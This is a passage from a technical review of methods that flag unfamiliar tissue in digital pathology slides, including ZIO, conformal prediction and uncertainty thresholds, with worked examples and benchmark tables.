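| AnoDDPM | Reconstruction (diffusion) | 88.6 | 48.2 | 915.6 |
| GANomaly | Reconstruction (GAN) | 39.5 | 65.0 | 1.5 |

AnoDDPM's performance fell to the level of guessing. Resetting its threshold for the Dutch hospital wouldn't have helped, because the model could no longer rank diseased slides above normal ones within that hospital. Small metastases explain only part of the drop, since its AUROC was only 53.9% even on slides with metastases at least 2 millimetres wide. A diffusion model trained on one laboratory's tissue may redraw another laboratory's healthy tissue inaccurately, producing differences that obscure those caused by the tumour.

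AnoDDPM was also slow. It would take about 23 minutes to process a slide with 1,500 patches, compared with five seconds for Ano-NAViLa, although the team ran the two on different graphics cards. Linmans and colleagues used faster sampling to make processing whole slides practical.

STFPM's 97.8% on the Korean nodes is hard to reconcile with its 27% in the larger benchmark, since both tests involved metastases in lymph nodes. The tests differed in training slides, image preparation and scoring. A method's published AUROC is a poor guide to how well it will perform when another team uses it.

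### Adding words to the detector

Song and colleagues' method, Ano-NAViLa, uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and captions so that a picture and its description get similar vectors. A pathologist approved 92 terms for normal lymph node tissue and 48 for abnormal tissue. For each image patch, the software gives more weight to the terms that match best and combines them with the patch's vector. A small trainable network then produces one vector for the normal terms, *h*ₙ, and another for the abnormal terms, *h*ₐ.

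The network trains only on normal patches. The anomaly score measures how far each vector points away from its average for normal tissue, where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors:

score = [1 − cos(hₙ, average hₙ)] + [1 − cos(hₐ, average hₐ)]

A tumour patch can therefore stand out because it matches "small dormant lymphocytes" less closely than a normal patch does, or because it matches a description of tumour buds more closely.

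On the Dutch nodes, the image vector alone gave an AUROC of 78.6%, and adding both sets of terms raised it to 85.9%. But the gain depended on how the software pooled the patch scores. When it averaged the highest 1% instead of taking the maximum, the terms lowered the AUROC from 79.0% to 77.0%. Much of the robustness seems to come from the pretrained image features, which alone outperformed all the other methods in the table on both collections.

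The abnormal terms also give the detector a description of the disease it is meant to detect. Song and colleagues took them mostly from a study of lymph node metastasis, then tested the detector on lymph node metastases. Testing it on a rare disease that the terms don't describe would be stricter, and closer to the test the Berlin biopsies provided.

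## Can detectors built for whole slides recognise unfamiliar cancers?

Detectors built for whole slides recognise many unfamiliar cancers from other organs, but they do less well on rare cancers of an organ they already cover. The largest test is of ZIO, a detector from Kahya and colleagues for use alongside the task of telling two common lung cancers apart. ZIO separated breast, colon and pancreatic cancers from lung cancer with slide-level AUROCs of 95% to 99%, but its AUROC for rare lung cancers was 87.0%.

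### One score from thousands of patches

A detector that scores patches must combine those scores into one score for the slide. Averaging them can hide a small area of unseen tissue, as in the stray bowel example, while taking the maximum lets any single patch cause a false alarm.

Suppose patch scores for known tissue follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for an unseen tumour average 3 with the same spread. A slide has 1,500 patches, 15 of which show the tumour. Those 15 patches raise the slide's average score by only 0.03 (15 × 3 / 1,500). If the patches vary independently, the rules compare as follows.

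| Pooling rule | Known slides flagged | Slides with 15 tumour patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average, threshold 0.042 | 5% | 31% |
| Maximum, threshold 3 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Maximum, threshold 3.98 | 5% | 93% |

Only one in 740 known patches scores above 3, but most slides with 1,500 patches contain at least one that does. Raising the threshold to 3.98 fixes this and still catches most of the tumours. The average does even worse if slides also differ from one another, for example in stain. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average catches just 7% of the tumours at the same false alarm rate, while the maximum still catches nearly 90%.

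The right threshold for the maximum patch score depends on the size of the slide. *Towards A Generalizable Pathology Foundation Model via Unified Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports an average of 127 patches for prostate slides from the PANDA collection and about 5,900 for lymph node slides from Camelyon16. A threshold of 3.98 would flag 0.4% of known slides with 127 patches and 18% of those with 5,900. Slide size matters less if the detector averages a fixed share of the highest scores, as the Berlin biopsy detector does with its top 10%.

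### Attention-based multiple-instance learning

Pathologists usually diagnose a slide as a whole, so most slides have no labels for individual patches. Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier from slide labels alone. In the standard form of this method, a slide counts as positive if at least one of its patches is positive, but the positive patches are not labelled.

The attention-based version learns how much each patch should count. If zᵢ is the feature vector of patch i, a small network with learned weights W and w gives the patch a number, aᵢ. Softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and the slide vector is the weighted average:

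aᵢ = wᵀ tanh(W zᵢ)

slide vector = Σ [exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)] zᵢ

A simple classifier then assigns a label to the slide vector. Suppose 15 patches of a known tumour each get an attention number of 5, and the other 1,485 patches get 0. The tumour patches make up 1% of the slide but receive 60% of the weight, so a small tumour can determine the diagnosis.

This can fail for an unseen tumour because the attention network learned its weights from known diagnoses. If the 15 unfamiliar patches also get 0, they contribute only 1% of the slide vector, the same as in a plain average. A detector that scores the slide from that vector would probably miss them.

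*Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection* describes a classifier with several attention branches, trained to differ from one another to improve detection. The classifier was trained on the two common lung cancers, and the unfamiliar slides showed lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour. The branches raised the AUROC from 83.0% to 84.9% and lowered FPR95 from 49.3% to 38.4%. These are modest results for tumours from such different organs.

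### A variational autoencoder inside the classifier

Another approach is to model the patches themselves. In *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) added a variational autoencoder to an attention-based classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs the patches' feature vectors, whereas the simple autoencoder in the Berlin study reconstructed their pixels.

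An ordinary autoencoder compresses each vector into one code. A variational autoencoder instead produces a range of likely codes, draws one at random and reconstructs the vector from it. Training rewards correct slide labels, accurate reconstructions, and codes whose distribution stays close to a standard normal.

For a new patch x with a randomly drawn code z, the software estimates how probable the patch is under the model:

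p(x) ≈ p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x)

The first term is high when the code reproduces the patch's vector well, and the second is high when the code is close to the centre of the standard normal distribution. Dividing by q(z | x) corrects for drawing the code from a distribution specific to that patch. The slide's score is the average of −log p(x) over all its patches, so a higher score means a less familiar slide.

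The team also built a simpler version with an ordinary autoencoder, which uses the average reconstruction error as its score. They trained both versions on lymph nodes from Camelyon16 and, separately, on prostate biopsies from PANDA. As unfamiliar slides, they used 26 lymph nodes with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, 27 prostate slides with artefacts such as blur and foreign tissue, or slides from the collection not used for training.

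The table gives AUROCs (%) with features from UNI, a pathology foundation model. The last column is the entropy of a standard attention-based classifier.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Variational, average | Variational, maximum | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, maximum | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node → prostate | 100.0 | 68.0 | 99.2 | 45.7 | 95.4 |
| Lymph node → lymphoma | 95.9 | 82.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 89.9 |
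| Prostate → lymph node | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 95.9 |
| Prostate → artefacts | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

When each slide was scored by its highest patch score, the ordinary autoencoder did worse than guessing in the first row but was almost perfect in the third, although both rows compare lymph nodes with prostate. Slide size is a likely reason. If patch scores are normally distributed, the highest of 127 averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 5,900 about 3.7. Large lymph node slides therefore tend to have high maximum scores, which hurts detection in the first row, where lymph nodes are the familiar tissue, and helps it in the third, where they are unfamiliar.

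The lymphoma test is the most relevant to unfamiliar cancers because the organ stays the same. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues obtained the lymphoma slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, and the familiar slides are also Dutch, so the difference between laboratories is probably smaller than in the tests across organs. Both versions beat the standard classifier in this test, but with only three training runs per model, the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

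The artefact result is surprisingly good, since artefacts covered no more than 17.5% of any slide and averaging should dilute their effect. A different stain or scanner could have raised the scores of all the other patches too. Clean slides from the same source as the 27 would have tested this, but the study didn't include any.

In one case, the ordinary autoencoder, trained on prostate, detected lymph nodes with an AUROC of 100% using its reconstruction error but only 33% using the entropy of its classifier, because the classifier was usually more confident about lymph nodes than about prostate.

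Training one model for both tasks made optimisation harder. With weaker features, the variational version's AUROC for finding prostate cancer was about two points lower than the other classifiers', but every model exceeded 98% with UNI features.

### Perturbed copies and learned prompts

StaDis adds a detector to a finished model without retraining it. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *StaDis*, measure how far a feature vector moves when the software perturbs the image:

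stability distance = ‖f(image) − f(perturbed image)‖

Suppose a perturbation moves one patch's features from (4, 1) to (3.9, 1.2) and another's from (3, 3) to (1.8, 3.5). The distances are 0.22 and 1.3, so the second patch's features are much less stable. The method works only if familiar and unfamiliar tissue differ in stability. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it doesn't measure distance to the training data, so an unseen tumour with stable features could be mistaken for familiar tissue.

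The team tested StaDis on abnormal tissue, using both patches and whole slides, and on rare cases and frozen sections. StaDis ranked first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in ten. But a known cancer keeps its correct label in a frozen section, so a detector scores well on the frozen-section tests by recognising a change of preparation. A high average across the three tasks therefore doesn't show that StaDis can recognise new tissue.

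*SCULPT* (2026) trains its detector with prompts, which are adjustable vectors that guide a model in the way written descriptions would. It aims to reduce the effect of ambiguous tissue on the model's output by using front-door adjustment, a method from causal statistics. When a hidden factor influences both a cause X and an outcome Y, the method estimates the effect of X through an intermediate variable M:

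P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(m | X) Σₓ′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′)

Here X is the slide, M the prompts and Y the label. The formula is valid only if X affects Y entirely through M and the hidden factor doesn't influence M directly. Training a prompt doesn't guarantee either condition, so SCULPT has to be judged on its test results. SCULPT reports better detection than earlier methods and produces maps of unfamiliar patches. Kahya and colleagues object that StaDis and SCULPT each cover only a few cancer types.

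### ZIO's prototypes

ZIO represents each known diagnosis by a prototype, a single vector that combines a written description with one example slide. It needs no training of its own because it uses existing vision-language models. One version uses TITAN, which produces one vector per slide, and another uses CONCH, which produces one per patch.

The software builds and uses the prototypes in four steps:

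1. It inserts synonyms for a diagnosis, such as "lung adenocarcinoma" and "LUAD", into several sentence templates. The text prototype is the average of the resulting vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. It computes the image prototype from one slide with that diagnosis. The patch version keeps only the ten patches that best match the text prototype and averages them.
3. It averages the text and image prototypes with equal weight and scales the result to length 1.
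4. It calculates the cosine similarity between a new slide and each combined prototype, then keeps the highest value. A low value means the slide is unfamiliar.

In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the text prototype for adenocarcinoma is (1, 0) and the image prototype is (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, so a known adenocarcinoma at (0.80, 0.60) scores 0.89 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.60, or about 0.98.

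| New slide | Vector | Text only | Image only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known adenocarcinoma | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Unseen tumour A | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Unseen tumour B | (0.42, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Compared with the known cancer, tumour A fits the description better and tumour B looks more like the example slide. Both tumours score below the known cancer only when the combined prototype is used. If all three slides score lower against the squamous carcinoma prototype, their combined prototype scores are final, and a threshold of 0.90 would flag both unseen tumours.

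The patch version is suited to finding slides that contain no known cancer, but it can miss a second cancer next to a known one. For each diagnosis, it averages only the ten patches in the new slide that match best, so a slide with ten typical patches of lung adenocarcinoma would pass even if the other 1,490 showed a different tumour.

### Breast, colon and pancreatic cancer

The familiar slides in the main test came from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), an American research programme, and showed lung adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma. The unfamiliar slides came from CPTAC, TCGA and the PLCO cancer screening trial. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar slides wrongly accepted as familiar. All figures are percentages.

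| Unseen cancer | Source | Whole-slide AUROC | FPR95 | Patch AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | CPTAC | 95.1 | 25.1 | 86.6 | 53.5 |
| Breast | PLCO | 95.7 | 27.0 | 96.4 | 15.9 |
| Breast | TCGA | 95.5 | 22.6 | 90.1 | 43.6 |
| Colon | CPTAC | 98.7 | 6.4 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Colon | PLCO | 98.8 | 6.6 | 96.3 | 19.0 |
| Colon | TCGA | 96.7 | 22.4 | 91.7 | 43.5 |
| Pancreas | CPTAC | 96.6 | 18.9 | 96.5 | 15.8 |
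| Pancreas | TCGA | 97.2 | 17.3 | 88.8 | 52.7 |
| Glioblastoma | CPTAC | 98.9 | 4.9 | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| Uterus | CPTAC | 93.7 | 37.7 | 95.0 | 24.0 |
| Melanoma | TCGA | 94.5 | 34.1 | 94.8 | 24.7 |

An AUROC of 95% still leaves many missed alarms. Of the 650 CPTAC breast cancer slides, about 163 would pass as lung cancer.

Kahya and colleagues repeated the test with 30 random choices of example slides. On CPTAC breast cancer, the image prototype alone averaged an AUROC of 91.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Adding the text description raised the average to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation to 3.2 points, so it makes ZIO less dependent on which slides are chosen. Using 50 slides per diagnosis instead of one raised the patch version's AUROC from 91.7% to 96.7% on TCGA colon cancer, but only from 86.6% to 87.1% on CPTAC breast cancer.

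ZIO's labels don't include these cancers, but the slides used to train its underlying models, TITAN and CONCH, probably include common cancers of the breast and colon. The test therefore can't show how ZIO would respond to a tumour absent from those slides.

Kahya and colleagues report using more than 14,700 slides across all their experiments. The slide counts in their dataset table add up to 14,731, but that total includes 649 brain tumour slides twice because two of the brain groups are also part of a third. There are 14,082 different slides.

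### Mahalanobis and softmax on the same features

The team compared ZIO with 40 other detectors, all starting from the same TITAN or CONCH vectors. ZIO had the highest average AUROC in both versions. The table shows whole-slide AUROCs (%) for five of the test sets.

| Unseen cancer | Softmax | Mahalanobis | One image prototype | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, CPTAC | 80.9 | 91.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
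| Glioblastoma, CPTAC | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 98.9 |
| Colon, PLCO | 77.9 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 98.8 |
| Breast, TCGA | 78.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| Pancreas, TCGA | 80.7 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |

The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 10 to 17 points higher than softmax's and within six points of ZIO's on all five test sets. The methods differed more in FPR95, the share of unfamiliar slides accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. On CPTAC pancreatic cancer, it was 79% for softmax, 51% for Mahalanobis and 19% for ZIO. With patch features, Mahalanobis beat softmax on four of the five sets, but its AUROC was only 62% to 84%.

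The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate the two lung cancers using the foundation-model vectors, then applied the 40 methods to that network. A ResNet is designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels in an image, but neighbouring numbers in a feature vector aren't related in the way pixels are. Training it on two labels may also have removed information about other tumours. ZIO avoids both problems because it compares slides using the foundation model's vectors directly.

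The team chose ResNet-18 because most of the older methods were designed for such networks. But a single image prototype per diagnosis, with no training and no text, beat Mahalanobis on four of the five sets. This suggests some of ZIO's advantage comes from leaving out the ResNet. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score calculated directly from the TITAN vectors would better test what the text adds.

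### Which familiar slides went with which cohort

The familiar slides changed between experiments, which affects what each result means.

| Unfamiliar slides | Familiar slides | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| CPTAC cancers of other organs | CPTAC lung cancer | Same consortium |
| TCGA and PLCO cancers of other organs | CPTAC lung cancer | Different source |
| PLCO rare lung cancers | TCGA lung cancer | Different source |
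| GTEx benign lung tissue | TCGA lung cancer | Different source, fixative and time of collection |
| EBRAINS brain tumours | Seven other EBRAINS brain tumours | Same collection |

In the whole-slide version, the TCGA and PLCO cancers were generally no easier to detect than those from CPTAC. They should have been easier if ZIO were mainly recognising the source. Breast cancer from all three sources scored between 95.1% and 95.7%, which is good evidence that ZIO responds to the cancer.

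The patch version's results are less convincing. Its AUROC for colon cancer was 81.2% when the slides came from CPTAC and 96.3% when they came from PLCO. Breast cancer showed a ten-point difference in the same direction. Pancreatic cancer showed the reverse, so the source of the slides can't explain all the results, but it may have helped the patch version in some tests.

Differences in tissue preparation within CPTAC complicate the comparison. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* describes CPTAC's lung adenocarcinoma, colon and glioblastoma slides as frozen tissue and its other slides as formalin-fixed. *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* describes the lung adenocarcinoma slides as formalin-fixed too. If the first description is right for the slides in ZIO's test, the colon cancer slides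 were frozen, like some of the familiar slides, which could have made the colon cancers harder to detect.

Kahya and colleagues interpret the similar results across sources as strong generalisation. The results support this for detecting unseen cancers, but they did not test whether ZIO accepts known lung cancers from a new source, which a hospital would also need. This gap matters because ZIO relies on similarity between vectors, and *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) warns that methods based only on distances between foundation-model vectors are likely to fail on slides from several sites.

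Their datasets include 623 PLCO slides of the two common lung cancers, which could have served as known tissue from a new source in such a test.

### Rare lung cancers and benign lung tissue

The 115 slides of rare lung cancers, such as small-cell and large-cell carcinoma, came from PLCO. ZIO had the best AUROC at 87.0%, ahead of Mahalanobis at 79.7% and ViM at 79.2%. The familiar slides came from TCGA, so the change of source may have affected all three figures. Comparing the rare cancers with common lung cancers from PLCO would have kept the source the same and given a result more useful to a hospital.

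ZIO did much better on 723 slides of lung tissue without cancer from the Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) project, which collects tissue from people who have died. Its AUROC was 97.6% for findings such as calcification and collapsed tissue, and 97.3% for conditions that can resemble cancer, such as inflammation and fibrosis. The Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of only 72.3% and 74.4%.

These slides differ from TCGA's surgical samples in more than diagnosis. GTEx preserves its tissue in PAXgene, an alcohol-based fixative, according to *The Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) Project*. *Inter-tissue coexpression network analysis reveals DPP4 as an important gene* reports that samples in the pilot phase went without a blood supply for an average of about seven hours. Cells begin to digest themselves after death, and GTEx pathologists grade this damage from 0 to 3, according to *PathQC*.

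Kap, Smedts and colleagues (2011), in *Histological Assessment of PAXgene Tissue Fixation and Stabilization Reagents*, divided fresh tissue specimens between PAXgene and formalin. PAXgene generally made the H&E stain more intense and damaged red blood cells, and lung tissue looked swollen. The pathologists considered the differences minor overall, but a network can detect differences that pathologists regard as unimportant.

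The fixative and the absence of cancer could therefore each explain part of the 97%. ZIO's prototypes describe two lung cancers, so healthy lung might match them as poorly as fibrosis does. Mahalanobis's low scores don't rule out an effect of the fixative, because the ResNet may have discarded information about it before the score was calculated.

Normal lung tissue from beside a tumour could help separate the explanations. CPTAC has such slides, from the same source as its lung cancers. If ZIO flagged them as often as it flagged the GTEx slides, the absence of cancer would be the likely reason for its high score. If it accepted them, the fixative or the changes after death would be more plausible reasons. Neither outcome would show that ZIO can recognise an unfamiliar lung disease.

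### Brain tumours from a single collection

The brain tumour test is better controlled because every slide came from the EBRAINS collection. Kahya and colleagues treated seven rare tumour types as known and the other 118 types as unfamiliar. They also tested two subgroups of the 118 separately. The figures are percentages for ZIO.

| Unfamiliar brain tumours | Slides | Whole-slide AUROC | FPR95 | Patch AUROC | FPR95 |
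|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphomas and related disorders | 142 | 97.0 | 15.2 | 86.3 | 44.6 |
| Meningiomas | 507 | 97.0 | 16.2 | 88.7 | 58.1 |
| All 118 unfamiliar types | 2,132 | 92.6 | 28.0 | 74.9 | 71.2 |

With whole-slide vectors, ZIO detected most unfamiliar tumours within the same organ, though it would misclassify more than a quarter of the full set as one of the seven known types. The patch version missed 71%. Kahya and colleagues suggest that patches lack the wider context needed to tell brain tumours apart. Keeping only ten patches per diagnosis may also contribute.

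Adding the text lowered FPR95 from 35.4% to 28.0% on the full set, but made little difference for the lymphoma group, where the image prototype alone had an FPR95 of 15.4%.

The team also compared ways of combining text and images in the patch version. On meningiomas, ZIO's AUROC was 88.7%, compared with 82.8% for averaging the separate text and image scores. Judging by the formulas, one reason may be that, with seven known diagnoses, a meningioma could match the description of one known tumour and the example slide of another, and averaging the two best matches would give it a high score. ZIO requires both matches to come from the same diagnosis. But it also uses text to choose the patches for its image prototype, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

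The brain experiment includes no comparison with the 40 older methods, because many of them need more training slides than are available for rare tumours. A nearest-neighbour score on the TITAN vectors needs no classifier and could have served as a baseline.

### Stain as something to detect

Kahya and colleagues also tested ZIO on IHC slides. When the known slides were H&E lung cancers, ZIO detected PLCO's IHC slides with an AUROC of almost 100%. They then treated the IHC slides as known and H&E brain tumours as unfamiliar. The whole-slide version again scored above 99%, but the text prototype alone scored only 14.7% on the EBRAINS tumours, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than the IHC slides.

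The team describes the second experiment as a test of robustness to stain changes, but ZIO scores well in it by flagging slides with a different stain. The brain tumours also differ in tissue, so stain may not be the only reason for the high scores. A test of tolerance to ordinary stain variation would check whether ZIO accepts known lung cancers in paler or darker H&E, and the IHC experiments contain no such slides.

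## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and what do false alarms cost?

A hospital should set the threshold according to how many false alarms it will accept for each slide of unseen tissue it catches. Unseen tissue is rare in most laboratories, so most alarms are false even with a good detector. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can hold the false alarm rate near a chosen level, but only while new slides resemble those used to set the threshold. After a change of scanner or laboratory, the hospital has to recalibrate the threshold on its own slides.

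### Ten unseen slides in a thousand

Suppose 10 of a laboratory's next 1,000 slides show unseen tissue. A detector that catches 90% of those slides and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. If a new scanner increases the false alarm rate to 26%, as in the shifted-threshold example, the detector still raises 9 true alarms but about 257 false ones. The table also includes a laboratory where 10% of slides show unseen tissue, roughly the share of rare findings in routine stomach and colon biopsies.

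| Unseen slides per 1,000 | Known tissue flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 26% | 9 | 257 | 3% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

If each false alarm takes two extra minutes, 50 of them add up to less than two hours and 257 to more than eight. Lost attention may do more harm than lost time. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software for prostate biopsies, warns that too many false positives could lengthen reviews and cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop taking alarms seriously. Alert fatigue is plausible when 29 of every 30 alarms are false.

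When the alarm misses a slide, the harm depends on whether a pathologist also reads it. If a pathologist reads every slide, they can still diagnose a tumour type that was absent from the training data, although the software's wrong label may influence them. If the software clears slides on its own, as the Berlin team proposed for some common findings, nobody checks the slide afterwards.

A hospital that clears slides automatically will therefore want a lower threshold, but false alarms increase steeply as the threshold falls. If the scores of known and unseen tissue follow normal distributions with equal spread, the detector above would have to flag 27% of known tissue to catch 99% of unseen tissue. Over 1,000 slides, that means about 220 more false alarms to catch, on average, 0.9 more slides with unseen tissue. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if missing one of those slides is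 at least 250 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which may well be true for an unexpected lymphoma but not for a harmless pigment.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It works with any finished classifier, but it needs a calibration set of labelled slides that played no part in training. The usual version has three steps:

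1. For each of the *n* calibration slides, the software computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold *q*. Here α is the error rate that the hospital tolerates.
3. For a new slide, it includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

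With 19 calibration slides and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, every label with a probability of at least 0.30 goes into the prediction set. A lung cancer slide with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gets one label. A slide with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both, so a pathologist has to decide.

The guarantee holds because, if the new slide is like the other 19, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the correct label.

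This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new slide with any calibration slide would not change the odds. A scanner that makes the classifier less sure of correct labels breaks this assumption, because it pushes new scores towards the top of the ranking. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the guarantee on lymph node patches from five clinics. They trained on three clinics and calibrated on 1,000 patches. The guarantee held for new patches from those three clinics but failed at the other two. It also failed when they changed only the proportions of tumour and normal tissue.

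Unseen tissue causes a more basic problem because it has no correct label for the set to contain. A hospital can apply the same counting to an unfamiliarity score instead. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of calibration slides that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The software flags a slide if its p-value is at or below the threshold α. For example, if four of 99 calibration slides of known tissue score at least as high as the new slide, then p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, and the slide triggers an alarm at α = 0.05. This threshold limits the average false alarm rate on known tissue to 5%, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of unseen tumours, which depends on the score.

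### Unusual prostate biopsies in Stockholm

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, assigned each biopsy from a Swedish prostate cancer screening trial a set of labels. Their classifier separates benign tissue from cancer, and they calibrated each label separately at 99.9% confidence. A biopsy counts as flagged if it got both labels. They tested the classifier on ordinary biopsies and on 179 unusual ones, including rare cancers and benign conditions that mimic cancer.

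| Biopsies | Total | Flagged | One label, correct | One label, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 794 | 175 | 618 | 1 |
| Benign mimics of cancer | 108 | 106 | 0 | 2 |
| Rare types of cancer | 71 | 37 | 33 | 1 |

Without conformal prediction, the classifier made 14 errors on the ordinary biopsies and 44 on the unusual ones. Conformal prediction prevented most of these errors, but on ordinary tissue it required about 13 reviews for each error avoided.

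It was much less selective as a detector of unusual tissue. It flagged 80% of unusual biopsies and 22% of ordinary ones, so if 10 in 1,000 biopsies were unusual, it would raise about 8 true alarms and 218 false ones. The correct label for each of the 179 unusual biopsies was also either "benign" or "cancer", so they aren't unseen tissue in the strict sense, although the classifier had seen few or no examples like them.

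Olsson and colleagues describe an empty set, in which no label qualifies, as a typical sign of a slide very different from the training data, but no biopsy in the table got one. If the two labels' probabilities add up to 1, a confidence level strict enough to produce two-label sets can't also produce empty ones. A looser level can, but it produces them when the classifier is undecided. For example, if a label needs a probability of 0.80, a biopsy with 0.60 and 0.40 gets no label. An unseen tumour that the classifier confidently calls benign gets the single label "benign" at either level.

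The calibration set was also too small to guarantee the 99.9% level. It contained 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. With *n* examples of a label, the lowest error rate that the counting argument can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.2% for benign tissue and 0.3% for cancer. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take at least 999 biopsies of each.

### How soon a new scanner shows up

The Stockholm team also tested whether conformal prediction could reveal a change of scanner. They trained a classifier only on Aperio images and tested it on 449 biopsies scanned on both Aperio and Hamamatsu machines. The error rate on the Hamamatsu images exceeded the tolerated rate at every level. The predictions remained calibrated on Aperio images of the same biopsies, so the change of scanner caused the failure.

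Olsson and colleagues then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to check whether predictions on new slides still matched those on the calibration set. The test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, but only 10 and 12 for two hospitals where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

The hospital figures may partly reflect differences between patients. Benign biopsies made up 56% of the calibration set but 33% and 71% of the two hospitals' slides, which also changes the distribution of predictions. The figure of 49 is more trustworthy because the team scanned the same biopsies twice. The test is applied to a batch of slides, so a laboratory can use it to decide when to recalibrate but not to find a single slide with a rare tumour.

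### Lung cancer thresholds fixed in advance

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, objected that earlier studies had chosen uncertainty thresholds by hand after seeing the validation results, which a hospital can't do for new slides. They set their own thresholds using only the training data, 941 TCGA slides of the two common lung cancers.

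The uncertainty score for each patch came from 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The software discarded patches whose uncertainty exceeded one threshold, then compared the average uncertainty of the remaining patches with a second threshold for the whole slide. On lung cancers from CPTAC, accuracy was 85.3% for all patients and 97.5% for those with confident predictions. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, keeping only confident predictions raised accuracy from 94.1% to 100%. The thresholds therefore transferred well for avoiding errors on known tissue.

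The team also applied the lung model to cancers from other organs, all from TCGA.

| Cancers outside the lung | Slides | Flagged as uncertain | Passed as confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous carcinoma | 4,015 | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Squamous carcinoma | 700 | 34.0% | 66.0% |

None of the possible labels was correct for the 4,015 slides in the first row, but 862 of them received a confident prediction. For the other two groups, Dolezal and colleagues counted a label as correct if it named the right cancer type, even though the organ was wrong. By that standard, 95.2% of confident predictions on adenocarcinomas were correct. All the confident predictions were wrong as diagnoses of lung cancer, and most of these slides passed the threshold.

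Each threshold was set to maximise Youden's index, which is the share of wrong predictions flagged plus the share of correct predictions passed, minus 1. The index weighs the two shares equally, however rare the errors are. If 15% of predictions are wrong, maximising it allows up to about six needless reviews for each extra error caught. If a hospital used it to find unseen tissue present on 1% of slides, it would allow up to 99 needless reviews for each extra slide caught. These ratios follow from how common the errors or unseen tissue are, so the threshold can be set without anyone deciding whether that many needless reviews is sensible.

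### TRUECAM

TRUECAM is software that adds checks around an existing classifier. Researchers at Vanderbilt and in Hong Kong developed it for the same two lung cancers. The figures here come from their preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, and are for the version built on SNGP, the distance-aware network.

The first check removes uninformative patches. The team sorted the feature vectors of the training patches into three clusters. Two clusters each contained mostly patches from one type of cancer. The team discarded the third, a mixed cluster that held two-thirds of the patches, and retrained the network. On new slides, TRUECAM ignores patches that fall into the mixed cluster. This improved accuracy by 2.8% on TCGA and 8.1% on CPTAC, whereas discarding as many patches at random reduced it.

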